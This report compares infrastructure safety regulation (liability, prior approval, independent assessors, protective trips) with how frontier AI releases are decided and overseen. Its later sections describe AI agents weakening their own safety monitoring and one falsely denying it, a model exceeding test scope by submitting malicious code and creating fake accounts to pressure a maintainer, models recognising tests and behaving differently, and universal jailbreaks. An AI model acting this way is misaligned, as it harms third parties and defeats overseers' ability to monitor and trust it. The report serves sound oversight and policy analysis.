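Either company could argue that scientific knowledge at the time was too limited for anyone to discover the defect. Countries may exclude this defence, as Finland does, while Germany keeps it. In this case the defence would probably fail even where it is allowed, because the owner's simulations had revealed the problem.

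If both companies are liable, the contractor can recover the full amount from either and leave them to divide it between themselves. The contractor's own carelessness, such as ignoring a barrier around the pipe, could reduce what the companies owe, but a maintenance firm's badly fitted gasket would not.

Criminal law also differs from country to country. Under British law, the three upsets would make it hard for the owner to prove that it had done everything reasonably practicable, since it could have kept the old controller or closed off the area around the pipe. The operator on shift, who had no time to act, would be at little risk of prosecution, but an engineer who had left the upsets out of the report to the hazard team would be at much greater risk.

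### How much protection approval gives

No regulator had approved the controller in this example, and approval would not have defeated the contractor's claim. Under the directive, a manufacturer can rely on compliance only if a legal requirement caused the defect. But if the product violated a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, the court presumes a defect. Such violations include leaving out a logging function that the law requires.

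Compliance helps a company more when it has to answer to a safety regulator. ORR expects a court to accept a risk assessment that follows the common safety method as "suitable and sufficient" under British safety law. A train operator that had followed the method would have a good defence to the charge that it assessed the risk badly, but a passenger could still claim that the train was defective.

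American law sometimes gives regulatory approval much greater force. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court ruled that a patient could not use state law to challenge the design of a heart catheter that the FDA had approved through its strictest procedure. Prior approval can therefore protect a manufacturer from such claims, even if the regulator was wrong and a patient was injured as a result. The ruling rested on wording in the medical-device statute, so it doesn't extend to a controller in a chemical plant.

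Courts disagree about how far assessors are liable for harm. In 1995 Britain's highest court decided that a ship classification society was not liable to the owners of a lost cargo, even though its surveyor had let the damaged ship sail after temporary repairs. In 2021 a Paris appeal court found the German certifier TÜV Rheinland negligent for certifying a breast-implant maker that had secretly used industrial silicone. The EU's top court had earlier left such liability to national law. An assessor of a trained model therefore cannot assume that only the developer will face claims, particularly if people are injured.

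### Could liability replace prior approval?

Some economists would let companies install what they like and make them pay for the harm. They argue that a company knows its equipment better than any official does, and that if it must pay for every injury, it has reason to buy each safeguard that costs less than the harm it prevents. But the economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that liability works poorly when the company cannot pay for the harm or is likely to escape a lawsuit.

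Suppose an accident would do harm *H*, the company has assets *A*, and victims would succeed in court with probability *q*. A safeguard that lowers the yearly probability of the accident by Δ*p* saves the company, on average,

Δ*p* × *q* × min(*H*, *A*)

Suppose an accident would do €2 billion of harm and the company responsible is worth €200 million. A back-up controller that lowers the yearly probability of the accident from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 would reduce expected harm by €1.8 million a year. If victims would win in court half the time, the company's own expected losses would fall by only €90,000 a year, because it can't lose more than it is worth. A back-up that costs €500,000 a year would therefore save society much more than it costs, but the company would have no financial reason to buy it.

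A tariff that excludes compensation has the same effect as a small *A*, even if the utility is rich. Compulsory insurance can make more money available, but it doesn't help victims who cannot prove their case. Money is also a poor remedy for death, so a family with full legal compensation may still have good reason to wish someone had checked the controller first.

Supporters of liability reply that courts and insurers act faster than standards bodies. They have a point. The standards for AI in safety functions are unfinished, while insurers can change a premium at the next renewal. The Hartford Steam Boiler company began inspecting and insuring American boilers in 1866, almost fifty years before engineers published the first national boiler code.

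But boilers exploded often, so the insurer had plenty of accidents to learn from. If a controller causes one serious accident in 5,000 years, an insurer will learn almost nothing from it before that accident happens. Insurers can also refuse to cover an unfamiliar risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. These don't concern valve controllers, but they show how a quick response can leave victims with less money to claim. Courts can be slow, and Strauss waited eight years for a final ruling on the fall.

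The argument for relying on liability is most convincing for accidents like the contractor's, where one person is hurt, the records survive and the companies can pay. A chemical plant that faces such claims, and whose insurer asks to see the retraining records, has good reasons to be careful even if it doesn't need a permit for each new model. The case for prior approval is much stronger for a remedial action scheme on the grid, because a wrong action could black out a region and the company would pay for only a small part of the losses.

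## What decisions to deploy frontier AI could borrow

A blackout can cost far more than the grid company responsible would ever pay. The same could be true of an accident with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Yet no American law requires a developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI to get a permit before releasing such a model, so the developer decides for itself, as a grid company does with new control-room software.

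### Who decides on a release

A developer usually tests a new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computers. The developer also runs alignment tests, which check whether the model acts as intended and stays within its instructions. It compares the results with a safety framework it wrote itself and decides which safeguards to add. Its leaders then approve or refuse the release.

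Frontier AI developers do sometimes decide not to release a model. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. An internal standard can therefore hold up a valuable product, but OpenAI wrote that standard, measured the model against it and could have changed it.

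A model can also gain authority long before its release. Developers use new models internally as agents that write code and run experiments. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers unreleased models and describes a review before internal deployment. An agent inside the company may be able to change the software that trains its successor, so internal deployment is not equivalent to keeping a controller in advisory mode.

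Employees can object, and California protects those who report serious dangers. Outside evaluators can object too, but they can't stop a release. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before deployment and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities (METR, 2026). It still judged, based partly on earlier trends and a little extra information from Anthropic, that the model probably could not fully automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Unlike these evaluators, the European Commission has been able to restrict a general-purpose model's access to the EU market since August 2026, though it does not approve models beforehand.

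| Practice in infrastructure | Closest frontier equivalent | Who can insist on it in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Stated scope of use | Usage policies, and limits on what an agent can access | The developer, or a customer for its own systems |
| Independent protection | Isolated computers, monitors, and filters for dangerous answers | The developer |
| Independent assessor | Outside evaluators such as METR | The developer, until Illinois requires audits in 2028 |
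| Staged authority with a way back | Internal use, then selected customers, then general release | The developer |
| Frozen version with replay | Fixed parameters and stored transcripts | The developer |
| Incident reporting | Reports to state authorities | California now, New York from January 2027 |

### A scope of use for a general model

An obstacle detector's scope of use might be daylight, no fog and speeds up to 60 km/h. A general model has no comparable list, because its users choose the task. One customer asks it to summarise a contract and another lets it administer a server. A usage policy rules out some purposes but doesn't show that the model is safe for the rest.

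One option is to authorise a particular use of a frontier model instead of the model itself. Rail authorities do something similar when they authorise a whole train rather than the trained model inside it. If a company wanted an agent to pay its invoices, the authorisation could limit the agent to 200 known suppliers and payments of up to €500, with no internet access and a person handling everything else. An assessor could test those limits without deciding whether the model is safe in general, and the company would be the duty holder.

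Something has to enforce the limits, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in July 2026. In one of its tests, Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). No real-world harm followed. The limits on the invoice agent should therefore be in the payment software, which would reject a payment of €600 however the agent had interpreted its instructions.

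Authorising uses also has limits. A stolen copy of a model that can plan cyberattacks would keep that ability, whatever uses had been authorised, and a public chatbot has no narrow use to authorise. Someone still has to decide whether to offer the model to the public, and which abilities to block. An authority also could not approve every use, because there are far too many. It could leave most of these decisions to the operating company, as British law does at chemical works, and require prior approval for uses where one mistake could spread widely.

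### Protection outside the agent's control

A pressure trip is convincing because the learned controller can't alter it. Some frontier AI companies have not kept their monitoring as separate from their agents. In October 2026, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI suggested that this could be harmless over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation. The equivalent on a distillation column would be a controller with access to its own trip settings, which an inspector would reject however good the controller's record was.

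Engineers can prevent this without knowing why the agents did it. They can run the monitoring on accounts that no agent can use and require a person to approve every change to it. Separation then works for the same reason as in a plant, but it takes more effort to maintain because agents write much of the developers' software and the monitoring is software too.

AISI concluded from its incident that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected, the same principle behind the trip. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes similar failures in four cases where Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. The same partner had built all four tests, so a shared weakness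 defeated the barrier repeatedly, as a shared pressure transmitter can in a plant. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames these incidents and AISI's on both poor operational security and the models' conduct.

An AI safeguard is least like a trip when it has to judge content. No simple rule identifies malicious code, just as none identifies people in camera images. Developers therefore often use another language model as the monitor, and the two models can make the same mistake. If a monitor normally misses one harmful attempt in 100 but misses half when given the agent's stated reasons, 50 times as many attempts succeed.

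Those reasons can be bad. When Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July test in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies and warn that such justifications could make monitoring harder. A developer can measure the problem by attacking its own monitors, and AISI has begun testing frontier companies' internal monitors this way.

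### Deliberate misuse

Cooling water can fail, but it does not look for the plant's weakest point. A person who wants to misuse a model does. Suppose a filter blocks 99.9 per cent of dangerous requests and each attempt is independent. The probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

If a safeguard blocks 99.9 per cent of attacks, the chance that at least one gets through is 63 per cent after 1,000 independent attempts and more than 99 per cent after 5,000. Real attackers do better, because they learn from each refusal and share what works. In February 2026, AISI published an automated method that generates "universal jailbreaks", inputs that get past a model's safeguards on many different requests, even against the best-defended systems. The 99.9 per cent block rate no longer applies once an attacker has one of these.

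A safety integrity level would therefore be nearly meaningless for a filter against misuse. But infrastructure has attackers too, and its regulators deal with them through security rules instead of permitted failure rates. A frontier developer can similarly check the identity of customers who want access to risky abilities, close accounts after repeated attempts at misuse, and pay outsiders to attack its safeguards. These measures make misuse slower and more expensive but don't rule it out. Most of them stop working for an open-weight model once the developer has published its parameters for anyone to download.

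Routine testing of dormant protection would carry over more easily. Technicians test a pressure trip at fixed intervals because a stuck valve gives no sign until someone needs it. If tests are *T* months apart and faults appear at random times, a fault lasts *T*/2 months on average before a test finds it. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a gap in a classifier for chemical and biological risks that it had not noticed for eleven months. A weekly batch of known dangerous requests, sent through every route customers use to reach the model, might have revealed the gap within days.

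### Assessors who depend on the developer

Frontier AI already has an equivalent of the independent assessor, but developers take part voluntarily. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which had all agreed to participate.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a closer parallel to a railway assessor's report. In it, three METR researchers examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods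 would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

An argument that rests on a model's limited ability gets weaker as models become more capable, so Anthropic can reuse little of this review for its next model. METR was also in a weak position because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during its checks.

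The terms have since improved. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), an article on a Japanese news site, reports that Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff would have nearly the same internal access as its own risk-assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. It can still redact confidential details, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other developers.

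Railways also keep technical details confidential, but the full file goes to an authority that can refuse to approve the train. METR's readers have neither the evidence nor the power to refuse deployment. A public body with access to the unredacted report would solve this without helping Anthropic's competitors.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and close social ties to the companies, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges is right that the comparison fails on authority, since a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

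METR's record of independent judgement is better than the criticism suggests. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report had also counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR accepted the conclusion only because of other evidence. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR published this finding nearly four months after the date the report covered, whereas a railway authority would receive such a finding before the train entered service.

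Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Annual audits are too infrequent for deciding on individual releases, but they could show whether a company follows its own framework.

### Staged authority and recognition of tests

Frontier developers already hand over authority in steps. An agent may first work on an isolated computer, then read the company's code and later change it. Reversing a step is quicker than at a chemical plant, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can return every customer to the old version at once. But it can't undo a payment an agent has made or recall parameters people have downloaded.

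The bigger difficulty is that a successful stage may prove less for a language model, which, unlike the valve controller at ENEOS, may detect signs that it is being tested and behave differently. Such signs are hard to remove. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in an isolated environment had identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators, despite AISI's initial countermeasures.

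Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction *f* of real tasks, recognises a fraction *r* of tests and always behaves well in those. It will then misbehave in only (1 − *r*)*f* of tests. After *n* clean tests, the zero-failure rule gives

*f* ≤ 3 / ((1 − *r*)*n*)

If the model recognises none of the tests, 3,000 clean runs support a bound of 1 in 1,000. If it recognises 90 per cent of them, the same runs support a bound of only 1 in 100. If it recognises all of them, no number of clean runs supports any bound. Evaluators also don't know *r*, the share of tests the model recognises, because a model can respond to the signs of a test without mentioning them in its written reasoning.

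Newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 when evaluators replayed the July scenario. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the models improved because of better training or because they recognised the test. Anthropic's risk report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, by an OpenAI researcher, argues that future experiments will reveal almost nothing new about how unconstrained models would behave.

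Bad behaviour in a test is still informative. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat it as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when they asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. In July it also treated real people as part of the simulation, a mistake that a model could also make once deployed.

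The best reply is to make the trial real by having the invoice agent pay genuine invoices with a €500 limit. The agent then has no artificial test to recognise, and the company can raise the limit as the agent's clean record grows. This works well for ordinary errors, but less well if a model's behaviour depends on how much authority it has, because good conduct at €500 would not predict its conduct at €5 million. Before granting that much authority, the company would need protection that works whatever the model does.

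### Frequent new versions

Most frontier models are frozen in service, as EPSF wants for trains. Exact replay is harder because language models' output is usually partly random, and the websites an agent visited may have changed since. Investigators can instead run the scenario many times and count how often the behaviour recurs, as AISI did with its simulated copies of the July test.

Anthropic found one of its four incidents only because it had stored transcripts, which record what its models wrote and did. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but the scan missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. In August, while preparing files for METR, staff found this set and then the fourth incident, which dated from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million for Claude to review,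 and Claude found no other cases as serious. Using Claude to check Claude's records has the same weakness as any monitor that resembles the system it watches.

Evidence about a model version can be out of date by the time an outsider has reviewed it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, covers Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. By then AISI had tested a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. In the autumn, Jurkovic and colleagues published their review of Anthropic's August report 97 days after the date that the report covered.

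A new frontier model also differs more from its predecessor than a retrained valve controller does, because the controller still moves the same two valves. The new model may be able to find software flaws that its predecessor could not, so the old protection may no longer be enough even if the new model misbehaves no more often.

A developer could adapt the change plans that the FDA accepts for medical devices so that new abilities trigger a full review. An assessor would check the test results before a version received any authority. Such a plan would save time only for modest updates. If a full review takes three months and major versions arrive every two months, the developer has to wait or the assessor has to work faster. Waiting is possible, because both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing some training to improve safety (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*).

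### What state laws make developers report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and carries a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of such a developer's annual revenue. A similar law in Illinois also takes effect at the start of 2027.

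A report about one model can warn every company that uses it, just as a report about one train can warn everyone who runs the same fleet. But someone has to notice the incident first. An agent's unauthorised access can be harder to notice than a pressure-vessel failure, which usually causes visible damage, because it may leave only a line in a log. California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from discovery, so for a January incident that the company discovered in August, the 15 days would have started in August.

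The legal definitions also leave out many near misses. California's definition, for example, covers deaths and injuries from a loss of control and some cases in which a model deceives its developer outside a test designed to provoke deception. An attack that harmed nobody during an evaluation by a foreign government body might well not qualify, yet evaluators learned a great deal from one. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, and AISI published an account on 4 August. Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, reports that AISI reviewed 122 runs across seven models and flagged 19. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) adds that AISI changed its testing procedures as a result.

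The owner of a remedial action scheme analyses each of the scheme's operations. Frontier developers couldn't do this for billions of conversations, but they could analyse every case where a monitor blocks an agent from leaving its environment or changing its own safeguards. If there are too many cases to analyse, that is a reason to reduce the agents' authority.

### Safety cases for frontier models

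A safety case would bring all this evidence together in one argument. AISI adopted the idea in August 2024, planning to sketch such cases for models more advanced than any that then existed. The same year, Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments into four kinds:

- The model is unable to cause a catastrophe.
- Outside measures would stop it from causing one.
- It would behave well even if it could cause one.
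- Other AI systems that people have good reason to trust judge it to be safe.

AISI's first template, in November 2024, was for arguing that a model is unable to cause a given harm. A developer using it would break the danger of cyberattacks into specific scenarios, choose test tasks to represent them, and show that the model fails those tasks. This argument was fairly easy to make when models were weak, but it is much harder for a model like Mythos 5, whose limits METR could not find. In May 2025, AISI followed with an example that relied on safeguards against misuse.

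Anthropic then tried the method on its own models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of these models contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions was "very low, but not fully negligible". The August 2026 report makes a more elaborate argument on misalignment, with eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that serious unknown misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from known problems. A reviewer can challenge each claim separately, which is an advantage over a general assurance. But an assessor has much less to check in a term such as "unlikely" than in a permitted failure rate.

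Critics of safety cases, including the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, have long objected that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. One British example is the Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" after some thirty years of flying and had treated the work largely as paperwork.

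A frontier developer has even stronger reasons to reach a favourable conclusion, because it can lose customers if it delays deployment. The miscounted survey answer in Anthropic's February report favoured Anthropic's conclusion. The error may have been innocent, but METR could catch it only because the company had put its argument in writing and shared the evidence.

Cotra, who works at METR, argues that auditing safety cases now would be premature because companies' claims about loss of control are too imprecise to verify and there are no settled ways to measure the risk. Cotra proposes instead that outside investigators form their own hypotheses about what could go wrong, look for evidence, and publish as much of it as possible. This would also reduce the bias that Leveson describes, because the developer would no longer choose all the questions.

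Even after an investigation, somebody still has to decide whether a particular model may have a particular kind of authority, and that decision needs a written case. The developer could write the case for deployment, while a separate team with the same access investigates and writes the case against it. Anthropic's August report includes a review by Claude, which is useful for finding gaps, but Claude cannot serve as the separate team because Claude models are the subject of the report. METR's embedded staff are better placed to write the opposing case, provided that Anthropic cannot end their access when it dislikes the result.
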